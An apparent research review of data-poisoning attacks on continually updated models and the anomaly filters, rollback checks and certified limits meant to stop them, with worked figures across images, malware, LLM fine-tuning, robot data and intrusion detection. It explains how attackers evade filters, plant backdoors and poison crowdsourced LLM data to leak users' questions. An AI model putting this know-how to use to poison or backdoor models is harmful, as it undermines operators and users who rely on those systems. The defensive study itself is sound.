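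The filter may also catch less poison when its features come from an older version of the model. In the photograph test, the poison arrived in the second task, so the features came from the model that the operator was about to update. In the digit test, the poison arrived in the fifth task, but the features still came from the model as it was after the first, and the one-class SVM caught only 18.2% of the poison. Images altered to give the current model a harmful gradient may leave clearer traces in that model's features than in those of an older version. If so, operators should compute features with their latest model. Repeating the digit test with features from the model after the fourth task would test this.

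Because an operator doesn't know in advance which kind of poison to expect, they could use two filters and discard every sample that either one picks. On the pixels of the digits, centre distance caught 88.8% of flipped samples when it discarded 3% of the data, and the one-class SVM caught 14.4% of clean-label samples when it discarded 2%. Together, they would discard at most 5% of the data and catch at least those shares of each kind. Centre distance alone would catch 98.5% of flipped samples if it discarded 5% of the data, but only 7.8% of clean-label ones. There is less reason to combine filters for photographs, because the one-class SVM on features caught over half of each kind by itself.

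Li and Ditzler had not yet tested any filters in 2022. Their evidence that the poison was hard to detect was a t-SNE map on which altered digits lay close to clean ones. Such a map isn't enough, because two groups can overlap in two dimensions even if a filter could separate them in the original data. In the later results, the one-class SVM caught 57.7% of clean-label samples when applied to the model's features, but only 2.3% when applied to the map of the photographs.

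### What the surviving poison can do

Liu and Ditzler counted how many poisoned samples each filter removed, but they didn't train a model on the remaining data. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy the filters would have saved.

A filter that catches clean-label poison no better than chance should prevent almost none of the damage. At a dose of 1%, this poison lowered generative replay's accuracy on the first task of split MNIST from 87.1% to 71.9%. Liu and Ditzler didn't run the filters on that dataset, but if the centre-distance filter did as poorly there as on the rotated digits, it would reduce the dose only from 1% to 0.97%, and nearly all of the 15-point loss would remain.

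On CIFAR-10 with generative replay, 1% of either kind of poison lowered accuracy on the first task by only 1.4 points, which is roughly within the margins of error. So the filters got their best result against clean-label poison on the dataset where that poison did the least harm. The comparison is imperfect because the damage tests poisoned the fourth and fifth tasks, while the filter test poisoned the second.

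Filtering out 58% of flipped samples would leave a dose of 0.44%, but Liu and Ditzler didn't measure the damage from any dose below 1%. EWC lost very little accuracy at 1%, so it would probably tolerate the smaller dose. Generative replay is more worrying because a 1% dose ruined its accuracy on the first task of split MNIST.

If only 2 flipped samples remain among 9,500, the danger is probably slight. With Liu and Ditzler's training schedule for EWC, 5,000 steps of 128 images, the model would see each flipped sample about 67 times. It might memorise those two images without changing how it classifies other 0s. But nobody has tested this for a concept that no longer appears in the training data.

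Paudice and colleagues did retrain after filtering, though with simple linear classifiers that learned only once. They added poison equal to 20% of the clean training data. Most of it was optimised to do maximum damage, with no attempt to look normal. They also tried flipping the labels of randomly chosen samples. The filter measured each sample's distance to the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted samples, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. The table gives the classifiers' error in percent.

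| Data and poison | Clean | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s, optimised | 3.7 | 39.1 | 7.0 |
| Spam, optimised | 11.2 | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| Spam, random flips | 11.2 | 18.0 | 14.9 |

On spam, the filter undid nearly all the damage from optimised poison but less than half of the damage from random label flips. The flipped messages were ordinary messages, so they were closer than the optimised poison to genuine samples of the class they were labelled as. On the digits, the filter kept the error from rising much further, but it was still almost twice as high as without poison.

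*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) tested the same four kinds of score on linear classifiers and is named after this trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection. Late poisoning may weaken the trade-off, because even samples that look almost normal can do noticeable harm when there are no correct examples of the old concept to counteract them.

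## Do anomaly filters work on malware feeds, language-model data and robot data?

Most filter results so far come from digits and photographs. In 2026, three groups tested filters on data that outsiders might supply to a working system: program files for a malware detector, questions and answers for a language model, and recorded movements for a simulated robot. The filters caught nearly all of one kind of malware poison but did poorly on the text and robot data.

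### Malware labelled as harmless

Security companies keep retraining their malware detectors on a feed of new files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) simulated this in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* with 12,500 files, half of them malicious. They used 40% of the files for the detector's first training set, 20% for the feed, 20% to train the filter, and the remaining 20% for testing.

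The attacker disguises malicious files by adding pieces of harmless programs, without changing what the files do. The lightest disguise adds two imports, which are entries in the list of outside functions a program uses. The heaviest adds eight imports and eight blocks of harmless content. The detector then trains on its old data plus the feed, in which the poisoned files are labeled "harmless". The last column of the table gives the threshold, the score above which the detector calls a file malicious.

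| Added to each poisoned file | Poison (%) | Malware caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0 | 94.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| Two imports | 2.9 | 86.0 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Two blocks | 5.8 | 93.4 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Two of each | 5.2 | 93.5 | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| Five of each | 6.7 | 93.0 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| Eight of each | 6.7 | 93.1 | 2.0 | 0.70 |

The most lightly disguised files did by far the most harm, with the least poison. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that these files lie closer to the detector's boundary between malicious and harmless. Another possible reason is that the added blocks make heavily altered files easy to tell apart from ordinary malware, so the detector could learn that files with such blocks are harmless without changing how it treats other malware. That would be a backdoor, and a test on ordinary malware wouldn't reveal it.

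The detector could still tell malware from harmless files after the worst attack. The chance that it scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one was 99.2%, the same as before the attack. But the threshold for flagging a file had changed. The operator sets it to keep false alarms rare, and a malicious file labelled harmless counts as a false alarm when the detector flags it, so the poison probably pushed the threshold up. If so, resetting it on a small set of correctly labelled files could recover much of the loss.

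Dolejš and colleagues report that the detector's performance stayed stable when the poisoned files had correct labels, but they give no figures for this test. The result doesn't show that clean-label poison is harmless to malware detectors, because the attacker had altered these files to evade a detector, not to damage one during training. Yang and colleagues designed a clean-label backdoor for malware, but much of its success came from evasion. On one dataset, their smallest trigger got 78% of malware past a classifier that had never trained on poison, and 86% past one that had trained on 1,000 poisoned files.

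### How the malware filter did

The filter consists of three classifiers. One uses how often each byte value occurs in a file, another uses the file's text and libraries, and the third uses its structure. A file enters the training data only if all three give it the same label. This isn't quite an anomaly filter, because the classifiers test whether a file is malicious, not whether it is unusual.

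The filter removed 95.6% of the poisoned files with the heaviest disguise and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural classifier alone caught 94.2% of the poisoned files, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. In a feed of 10,000 files, the filter would remove 478 of 500 poisoned files and about 1,470 clean ones, lowering the poisoned share from 5% to 0.27%. People could check the rejected files, but Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, so a large company could hardly check every rejected file.

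The 95.6% applies to files that lowered the detection rate by less than two points. Dolejš and colleagues give no such figure for the lightly altered files, which lowered it by almost nine points. They write that the structural classifier easily spots added imports, but also conclude that small changes are stealthier.

The filter may catch a smaller share of these files. The attacker tests each disguise on a stand-in classifier trained on public data. Judging by the published figures, this classifier mistook about 31% of the malicious files for harmless ones before any change, and adding two imports raised the share only to 32.6%. If the poison consists of the files that fooled the stand-in, nearly all of the lightly altered poison was malware that was already hard to recognise, and the filter's classifiers might miss much of it too. Dolejš and colleagues also don't report how well a detector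 performs after training on the filtered feed.

### Poisoned text from users

Companies often fine-tune language models on questions and answers that users contribute. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a privacy attack in which a contributor submits poisoned examples to make the model reveal other users' questions. The attack isn't meant to make the model forget anything. With 100 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.4% of the other users' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4% without poison.

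They then mixed the 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary maths examples and tried to find them with three text anomaly detectors, known as CVDD, DATE and SIK. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2%, judging by the instructions alone, the responses alone, or both together. Furukawa and Oprea scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of the poison that the detector flags):

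$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that finds no poison. Flagging 2% of these examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02.

| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

Five of the nine tests found no poisoned examples, and only CVDD did clearly better than chance. Its best result, on responses, had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. That works out at 103 flagged examples, 38 poisoned and 65 clean, with about 60 poisoned examples left in the training data. CVDD may have done best on responses because a poisoned response is a maths question rather than the usual worked solution.

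Furukawa and Oprea asked a language model to check whether each example suited the task, answered the question and was safe. It did no better than chance at finding poisoned examples, with an F1 of 0.024. Judging by its precision and recall, it rejected roughly 230 clean examples to find 4 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were well written and on topic, so these checks gave little reason to reject them.

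Simply counting repeated instructions might have exposed the poison better than the detectors did. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running each detector. On instructions, DATE had a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.02, which is consistent with it finding two of only five distinct poisoned instructions. If so, the attacker had used each instruction about 20 times, and removing duplicates hid the repetition. However, an attacker could easily evade a count of repeats by varying the wording.

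These results don't measure how well filters would catch text meant to make a model forget, but such text needn't look unusual either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken what a model learned in earlier safety training. A filter for unusual or harmful text isn't designed to remove those examples.

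### Robot data that stays within the normal error

A world model predicts what will happen next if a robot takes a given action. The robot plans by using the model to simulate many possible actions and choosing the most promising. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) started with models trained on a million clean records of simulated robots. Each record contains the robot's state $s$, its action $a$ and the next state $s'$. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 more records, in which an attacker who knew the model's parameters had altered up to 10% of the next states.

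To screen the new records, the operator can compare each one with the prediction of the model from before the update, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

$$e(s,a,s')=\lVert s'-P_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\rVert$$

If the model predicts that a leg will end up at position 2.0 and the recorded position is 2.1, the error is 0.1. The model's predictions are never exact, so even clean records have some error, and the attacker keeps the errors of altered records close to the range for clean records.

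The table shows the robots' scores on tasks the models had already learned. It also gives the average error of the new records as a fraction of the size of the prediction.

| Task | Score, clean | Score, poisoned | Error, clean data | Error, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 775 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Humanoid running | 584 | 515 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Dog running | 637 | 478 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
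| Cheetah running | 838 | 806 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Robot arm playing soccer | 1,724 | 1,479 | 0.046 | 0.051 |

The averages make the poison look better hidden than it was, because nine-tenths of the records in each poisoned set are clean. For the cheetah, a rise of 0.006 in the average error means a rise of about 0.06 in each altered record. That would put the altered records at roughly three times the normal error, so a threshold might have caught many of them. The running dog is more worrying because its score fell by a quarter even though the altered records were only about 20% further from the prediction than normal.

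Hu and colleagues also tried a detector that adds up excess error along a whole recording, so that many small deviations in a row can raise an alarm. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it flagged 8% of the poisoned recordings and 6% of the clean ones. It flagged 40% of the recordings poisoned by a less stealthy version of the attack. The test on the walking humanoid had only ten recordings of each kind, and the detector flagged one poisoned recording and one clean one.

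Another defence, called TRIM, repeatedly discards the records with the largest errors during training. It seems to have worsened the attack's effect on the walking humanoid. A stronger version of the attack lowered the score to 521 without TRIM and to 183 with it, although scores varied enormously between trials. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean records and kept poisoned ones. If it discarded 20% of the data, all of it clean, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%. The model would also lose the records it predicts worst, which are probably the most useful for training.

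One small experiment comes close to testing whether late poisoning of one task damages another. Hu and colleagues took a world model that had learned several tasks and fine-tuned it on poisoned soccer data, which the attacker prepared without access to that model. It scored 1,115 on soccer, compared with 1,380 for the natural model, and 1,064 on pushing, compared with 1,290. The pushing scores varied by about three times that drop, so this is weak evidence that the poisoning damaged the pushing task.

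### Comparing the three filters

| | Dolejš and colleagues | Furukawa and Oprea | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for comparison | Classifiers trained on separate files | Other contributed text, or a language model's judgement | The model's own predictions before the update |
| Poison caught | 95.6% of heavily altered files | 39% at best | 8% of pushing recordings |
| Clean data lost | 15.5% | 1.3% | 6% of recordings |
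| Harm measured | Missed malware | Leaked training data | Lower scores on a learned task |

The malware filter had the best reference because its classifiers had learned from separate, correctly labelled files. But it discarded far more clean data than the others, so their catch rates can't be compared fairly. The text detectors could flag at most 2% of the examples and might have caught more poison with a higher limit.

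Labels made a clear difference only for malware. The text and robot data have no class labels, but the model learns to produce the response in the text data and the recorded next state in the robot data, so these play a similar role. Flipped labels stand out because they contradict the old model's output, but Hu and colleagues' attacker spreads the damage over many small mismatches.

Only Hu and colleagues clearly measured harm to something the model had learned before the update. Dolejš and colleagues measured how well the detector still recognised malware in general, but they retrained it on all its old data, so this isn't late poisoning in the strict sense. Furukawa and Oprea didn't measure forgetting. TRIM is also the only one of these defences with results from a model trained on the data left after filtering.

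### Intrusion detection and streaming data

A filter can check data against physical laws instead of relying on an old model's accuracy. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), Nijsse, Su and colleagues consider water plants that jointly train a model to detect attacks on their equipment. Before a plant can contribute, its data must obey rules such as conservation of mass, which requires the level in a tank to match the water flowing in and out. The rules rejected none of 25 honest batches, but with so few batches the true rate of false rejections could be around 10%. Across five ways of combining the plants' updates, the check prevented 78% of the loss in attack detection that poisoning would have caused. The check works only where the plant has sensors. On one test system, nine rules revealed just 20 of 35 known attacks.

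Very small doses of poison are a problem for any filter. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a network-intrusion detector by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training data. At that dose, a filter that removed 1% of the data would discard about a thousand clean records for each poisoned one, even if it caught every poisoned record. Spelter and colleagues instead search the trained model for signs of a backdoor.

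Drift alarms were an unreliable sign of poisoning when *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested classifiers on a stream of network data. One classifier set off 13 alarms with no poison, 13 when 40% of the labels were wrong and 10 when all of them were. Another set off 0, 15 and 10 under the same conditions. Some of the classifiers also seem to have learned very little. Their accuracy of 94.2% and precision of 88.8% are what a classifier would get by giving every record the more common label, so their apparent resistance to poison means little.

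Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) made the clearest measurement that year of forgetting in intrusion detection, though without a filter. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, they trained a detector on four tasks in turn, with a replay buffer. When an attacker with access to the buffer flipped every label in it, final accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as with no replay. The two classes in the last task make up 0.52% of the test data, so the detector had apparently lost everything it had learned before. When the attacker put a backdoor in the buffer instead, accuracy stayed above 97%, but in the tests with valid estimates, at least 95% of attacks with the trigger passed as harmless.

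Ariffin and colleagues recommend checking the buffer for anomalies but don't test this. A filter that screens only incoming data wouldn't help, because this attacker changes examples already in storage.

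## What if the attacker plans around the filter, or the filter itself keeps learning?

Most attackers in these filter tests didn't adapt their poison to the filter. An attacker who expects a filter can make each sample look more normal, but that usually also makes the sample less harmful.

### Giving up strength to avoid detection

*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* starts with an attack designed only to do as much damage as possible to a linear classifier. When the researchers mixed two of its poisoned samples with 40 real ones, an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and a nearest-neighbour distance filter all gave the poisoned samples the highest anomaly scores on each of three datasets. After the researchers added a penalty for unusual samples to the attack, the poisoned samples usually no longer stood out.

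In their test on a small artificial dataset, one poisoned sample among 50 clean ones lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter that rejected any sample too far from its nearest neighbour, an attacker who knew the threshold could lower accuracy only to about 94%. The filter didn't catch the poisoned sample, but it prevented roughly three quarters of the damage by forcing the attacker to keep that sample close to clean data.

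The filter's strictness hardly affected final accuracy, which varied by no more than 0.3 points even though the loosest threshold was five times the strictest. The researchers still prefer a strict filter here but warn that it would also reject genuine drift. Judging by these figures, a loose filter might suit a model that has to accept new concepts, though one artificial dataset is weak evidence.

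### A limit on the total damage

An attacker with many samples can afford to make each one weak, so the operator needs to know how much harm all the admitted samples could do together. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* gives an approximate limit for an operator who filters the data and then trains on what remains:

$$\text{test loss}\;\lesssim\;\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

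Here $L(\theta;\mathcal{D}_c)$ is the total loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the $n$ clean samples, $\ell$ is the loss on a single sample, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all samples the filter would admit. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned samples.

Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data, and no sample that can pass the filter has a loss above 2 under that model. With 3% poison, its average loss on the clean and poisoned data together is at most 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Training minimizes this combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss is also at most 0.09. Because losses are never negative, the clean samples contribute no more than 0.09 to it. If the filter admitted samples with a loss of 10, the limit would be 0.33. The filter affects this limit through the highest loss it would admit, and its catch rate doesn't enter the formula.

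The limit assumes that the model does about as well on test data as on training data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean samples that matter. It also assumes a convex loss, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Neural networks don't meet this condition. The simplest version also assumes that the attacker can't influence the filter.

Late poisoning adds another problem, because the limit applies only to test data of the same kind as the clean training data. If the model were updated on 8s and 9s, the limit would cap the damage to those digits but not to 0s and 1s, which are no longer in the training data.

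Even within its scope, the protection varies widely between datasets. The researchers gave the filter the true class centres and two rules. One measured ordinary distance to the class centre, and the other, called the slab rule, measured distance only along the line joining the two centres. On 1s and 7s, none of their attacks raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker much more room to move without crossing the filter's boundary.

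Filters that have to estimate the centres from poisoned data failed badly at 30% poison, but the researchers could still guarantee a low loss on the digits with up to 5% poison. The *PACOL* experiments used the same range of doses, but they used neural networks and attacked an old task.

### Poison that works as a group

The same three researchers next designed attacks to get past several filters at once. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* tests these attacks against five filters: distance to the class centre, the slab rule, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, loss under a model trained on all the data, and distance from the main directions in which the data varies. Despite the filters, 3% poison raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks they tried could evade these filters.

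The new attacks exploit different weaknesses in two types of filter. Filters based on neighbours miss poisoned samples that form a tight group, even when the whole group is far from real data. A filter based on class averages is harder to evade this way, but a small amount of poisoned data barely changes the averages, so the attacker can predict which samples the filter will accept and search for the most harmful ones among them.

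Discarding samples that the trained model fits badly doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can choose poison that the damaged model fits well. Researchers have also found that stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single sample, can make a model more vulnerable.

These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and they attacked linear classifiers that trained only once. The poisoned messages were lists of word counts, which a person might have found odd. But the result still undermines tests in which the attacker ignores the filter, and most catch rates measured so far come from such tests.

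### When the model updates after every sample

In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied linear classifiers that take one training step per sample. They asked how many poisoned samples an attacker would need to turn the classifier into a model of the attacker's choosing. The attacker knows the filter but can't change the clean starting data that the operator fits it to.

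If the filter only limits the length of each input vector, the attacker needs very few samples. This number grows with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so getting ten times closer to the target takes only a fixed number of extra samples. A filter based on distance to the class centre can be just as weak if its threshold is loose. If the threshold is strict enough to exclude every sample that would push the model towards the target, the attacker can't reach the target with any number of samples. Wang and colleagues consider the slab rule the most promising of the filters they studied. They also found that filters work best when the classes are well separated and the data has few dimensions, which fits the contrast between digits and film reviews.

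Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated limits on the damage from an attacker who watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned sample accordingly. They then searched for a learning rate and a regularisation strength that keep both the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss low. In tests on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% poison, every attack they tried did less damage than the calculated limit.

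Bose and colleagues' method can in principle cover an attacker who targets data that no longer arrives, such as an old task. But in their image experiments, the attacker targeted the same kind of data that the model was receiving. They worked out the limits only for linear classifiers and for estimating an average, and left neural networks to future work.

### A filter that follows the data

The strongest of these guarantees hold only if the attacker can't change the filter. That is a problem in continual learning, because a filter frozen after the model has learned the digits 0 to 7 would probably reject the first 8s. If the operator keeps refitting the filter to the data it accepts, the filter can adapt to the 8s, but an attacker can then shift it gradually.

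Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move such a filter. For example, a filter for points on a line might accept anything within a radius of 1 around its centre, which is the average of the last 100 points it accepted. At the start, all 100 points are at 0. The attacker wants the filter to accept a point at 2, so the centre has to move to 1.

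An attacker who supplies every new point can do this easily. A first point at 1 is just close enough to pass, and it replaces one of the old points and moves the centre to 0.01. The next can be at 1.01. After 70 points, the centre has passed 1. Kloft and Laskov analyse a slightly simpler version, in which each new point replaces a copy of the current average instead of the oldest point. The centre then moves by exactly a hundredth of the radius each time, so the attacker needs 100 points to reach 1.

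Now suppose the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the points, and the rest are clean points at 0. The clean points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the centre settles at a distance $D$, the attacker's points are at $D+1$, and the average has to satisfy

$$D=\nu(D+1)+(1-\nu)\cdot 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

| Attacker's share of the points | Where the centre settles on average |
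|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

On average, an attacker with a 10% share can't drag the centre to 1, however long the attack lasts. With a window of only 100 points, chance can carry the centre somewhat further than the average.

The formula also assumes that the filter keeps accepting the clean points. Once the centre is beyond 1, the filter rejects the points at 0, so only the attacker's points get in and nothing pulls the centre back. Real clean data is spread out, so the filter would start rejecting some of it sooner. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator restore a safe earlier version of the filter and pause its updates if it rejects more than a set share of normal data. With that share set at 0.5%, the limit for an attacker who supplies 10% of the points rises only from 0.111 to 0.117.

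They tested the theory on real web requests, using 20 kinds of attack on web servers. These attacks were already close to the filter's boundary, so the attacker had to move the centre by only 0.06 to 0.18 of the radius. According to the formula, this would require control of about 5.5% to 15% of the traffic. For one of the hardest attacks, the formula predicted 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

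By this formula, the 1% to 5% doses in the *PACOL* experiments could hardly move such a filter if the poisoned points were spread evenly through the data. A supplier who provides a whole task is more dangerous, because the attacker's share can be close to 100% during that delivery. A longer memory helps against such bursts. The 70 points that moved the 100-point average by a full radius would move a 10,000-point average by only 0.007 of a radius.

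But a filter with a long memory is also slow to follow genuine change. If it keeps every past point, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance. Moving the centre by three radii would take about 1,900 points, compared with 300 in Kloft and Laskov's simpler version. The filter would be just as slow to adapt to real 8s that differ from everything before them. The safeguard has a similar problem, because a new concept would also cause a sudden rise in rejected clean data. Kloft and Laskov derive their limits by assuming that the normal data doesn't drift, so the limits don't resolve this dilemma.

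An operator can avoid some of it by fitting a new filter to a small hand-checked sample of each new task's data, but poison that looks normal can still pass.

### Using the model itself as the filter

*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) proposed a filter that needs no separate detector. It rejects a new sample if the current model gives the sample's label a probability below a threshold, which the paper set to 0.1.

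They tested this on MNIST with a simple linear classifier and 10% poison designed to make it confuse 6s with 9s. Without the filter, the error between those two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With the filter, the attack had no visible effect, and filtering did no harm when there was no attack.

The attacker in this test doesn't seem to have planned around the filter. A sample whose label gets a probability of 0.01 pulls on the model with a strength of 0.99, and one that just passes the filter still pulls with a strength of 0.9. An attacker who knew the threshold could therefore keep most of each sample's strength by using samples that just pass, if they could find them. Poisoned samples that pass the filter might also make the model less confident in the right answers, which would let more poison through later.

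A higher threshold would limit the pull further, but Collinge and colleagues warn that it would also stop the model from adapting to drift. For new classes, even a threshold of 0.1 is probably too high, since a model that has never learned the digit 8 would reject nearly every genuine 8. The filter makes more sense when all tasks share the same labels, such as even and odd, and the model can already make reasonable guesses about new data.

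Their second defence combines two classifiers, one with a learning rate a thousand times that of the other. The fast one adapts quickly to genuine changes, and the slow one resists short attacks. The system weights each by how well it does on 200 clean validation samples. In a test with 17% poison, it gave the fast classifier 92% of the weight before the attack and 8% during it, then switched back once the fast classifier had recovered.

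This is a sensible compromise between a frozen model and one that changes quickly, but a long attack would eventually damage the slow classifier too. For late poisoning, the validation samples would also have to include the old tasks. Otherwise, the system would not switch when the fast classifier forgot 0 and 1.

### Looking for what the poison has in common

A filter can look for patterns that the poison needs in order to work, instead of checking whether each sample looks strange. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *TraceGuard*, for datasets of images paired with text. They argue that the poisoned pairs together have to push the model towards the same result, which tends to leave traces across the dataset even though each pair can look ordinary. For example, the same uncommon phrase may appear with many different pictures, or a picture may resemble others whose captions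 are about something else.

TraceGuard measures six such features, using pre-trained models that stay fixed. It turns them into five rankings and counts in how many of the five each pair is among the most suspicious 10%. It then selects one of the rankings and decides how much of the top to remove by maximising

$$p\,\big(c(S_p)-2\big)$$

where $S_p$ is the top share $p$ of the ranking, and $c(S_p)$ is the average count inside that group minus the average count outside it. Suppose the difference is 3.5 for the top 5%, 3 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%. The formula gives 0.075, 0.10 and 0.04, so TraceGuard starts with the top 10%. It can then replace this group with one that fits better, such as all the pairs that share a suspicious phrase. The operator never has to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

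In tests of 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Among the other filters, the one that caught the most poison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attack's success rate was 1% or less in 13 of the 19 configurations.

A little surviving poison can do a lot of harm. In one of the exceptions, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate experiment, removing all the poison lowered the attack's success rate to 1.6%.

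Li and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of TraceGuard. Some had to weaken their attacks to hide them. When the attacker changed both the images and the wording in an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison, but the attack's success rate without any defence fell from 87% to 8%. In another attack, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poison caught from 100% to 13% without lowering the attack's average success rate when there was no defence. After filtering, this version succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original.

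TraceGuard was also unreliable at detecting small doses of poison. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, the filter missed all of it at each of the four doses they tried below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. Yet in the main test it caught every poisoned pair from the same attack, at a dose that the published figures imply was only about 0.3%. Its success evidently depends on the rest of the dataset as well as on the dose.

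TraceGuard hasn't been tested against late poisoning attacks, which plant a false association in a model. Li and colleagues filtered each dataset as a whole, not as a series of updates. In their tests on clean data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of each dataset from a single source, but 20% of a mixture of four sources, including 41% of the pairs from one of them. An update that combines familiar data with a new concept is also a mixture, so the filter could discard much of what the operator wanted the model to learn.

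## What helps when every sample looks normal?

If a supplier blurs every image in a delivery, a filter that compares the images with one another will find no outliers. The update may still change the model in an unusual way. An operator can look for that change after training, limit how much an update can change the model, or train on trusted old examples that counteract the poison.

### Train, check and roll back

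Pawlak and colleagues propose rolling back suspect updates. The operator saves the model, trains it on the new task and measures how much it has changed. If the change is too large, the operator restores the saved model and skips the task.

To measure the change, the operator runs the new task's images through the model before and after training. For each layer, they average the activity over all the images and compute the distance between the two averages. Pawlak and colleagues add up these distances layer by layer and plot the running total, which climbs more steeply for poisoned tasks. Their measure of steepness is the angle $\beta$ of a straight line from the first point to the last. If $v_l$ is the distance for layer $l$ and the $L$ layers are evenly spaced on the plot, then

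$$\tan\beta=\frac{v_2+v_3+\dots+v_L}{L-1}$$

The test checks whether the average change across all layers except the first exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the operator trains several times on an early task they believe is clean, using different random starting conditions each time. They can then use the largest angle from those runs or a less demanding value.

The tests used tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes, with either all or half of the classes corrupted. The table gives percentages for four thresholds.

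| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Caught, all classes corrupted | Caught, half corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 2 | 80 | 60 |
| 90th percentile of clean angles | 2 | 85 | 70 |
| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 9 | 95 | 70 |
| 75th percentile | 20 | 95 | 80 |

Corrupting half the classes did more damage to later tasks than corrupting all the classes, even though it is harder to catch because it changes the data less. The 90th percentile looks like the best threshold, but using it detected only three more of the 40 attacks than using the largest angle, and Pawlak and colleagues compared the thresholds on the same tasks they used to report results.

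### How often would an alarm be right?

The detector, with the largest clean angle as its threshold, classified 92.3% of tasks correctly when the attacker corrupted all classes and 86.2% when the attacker corrupted half. Pawlak and colleagues write that 92% of their test tasks were clean. If so, these results are poor, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%.

However, their detailed results fit a different split, of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, with a single false alarm. The detector would then have been right about 44 + 16 = 60 of 65 tasks in one test (92.3%) and 44 + 12 = 56 of 65 in the other (86.2%). Never raising an alarm would have scored only 69%.

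On these numbers, over 90% of the alarms were right, but nearly a third of the tasks were poisoned. If a share $\rho$ of updates are poisoned, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of clean ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\rho r}{\rho r+(1-\rho)f}$$

If 8% of updates were poisoned, 76% of alarms would be correct under full corruption and 70% under half corruption. If 1% were poisoned, those figures would be 27% and 21%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it is based on one false alarm in 45 clean tasks. The true rate could be as high as 12%, and then only 37% of alarms would be correct even with full corruption and 8% of updates poisoned.

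False alarms may be more common in practice because all the clean test tasks came from CIFAR-100. An update with a new kind of image could change the model more than the task that set the threshold, which would again make drift hard to tell from poison.

It's also unclear whether the detector would detect flipped labels at doses of 1% to 5%. It measures the model's response to the new task's images, and nearly all of them are clean at those doses. A digit classifier could learn to misclassify 0s while responding to 8s and 9s much as it would after a clean update.

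### What a rollback gives up

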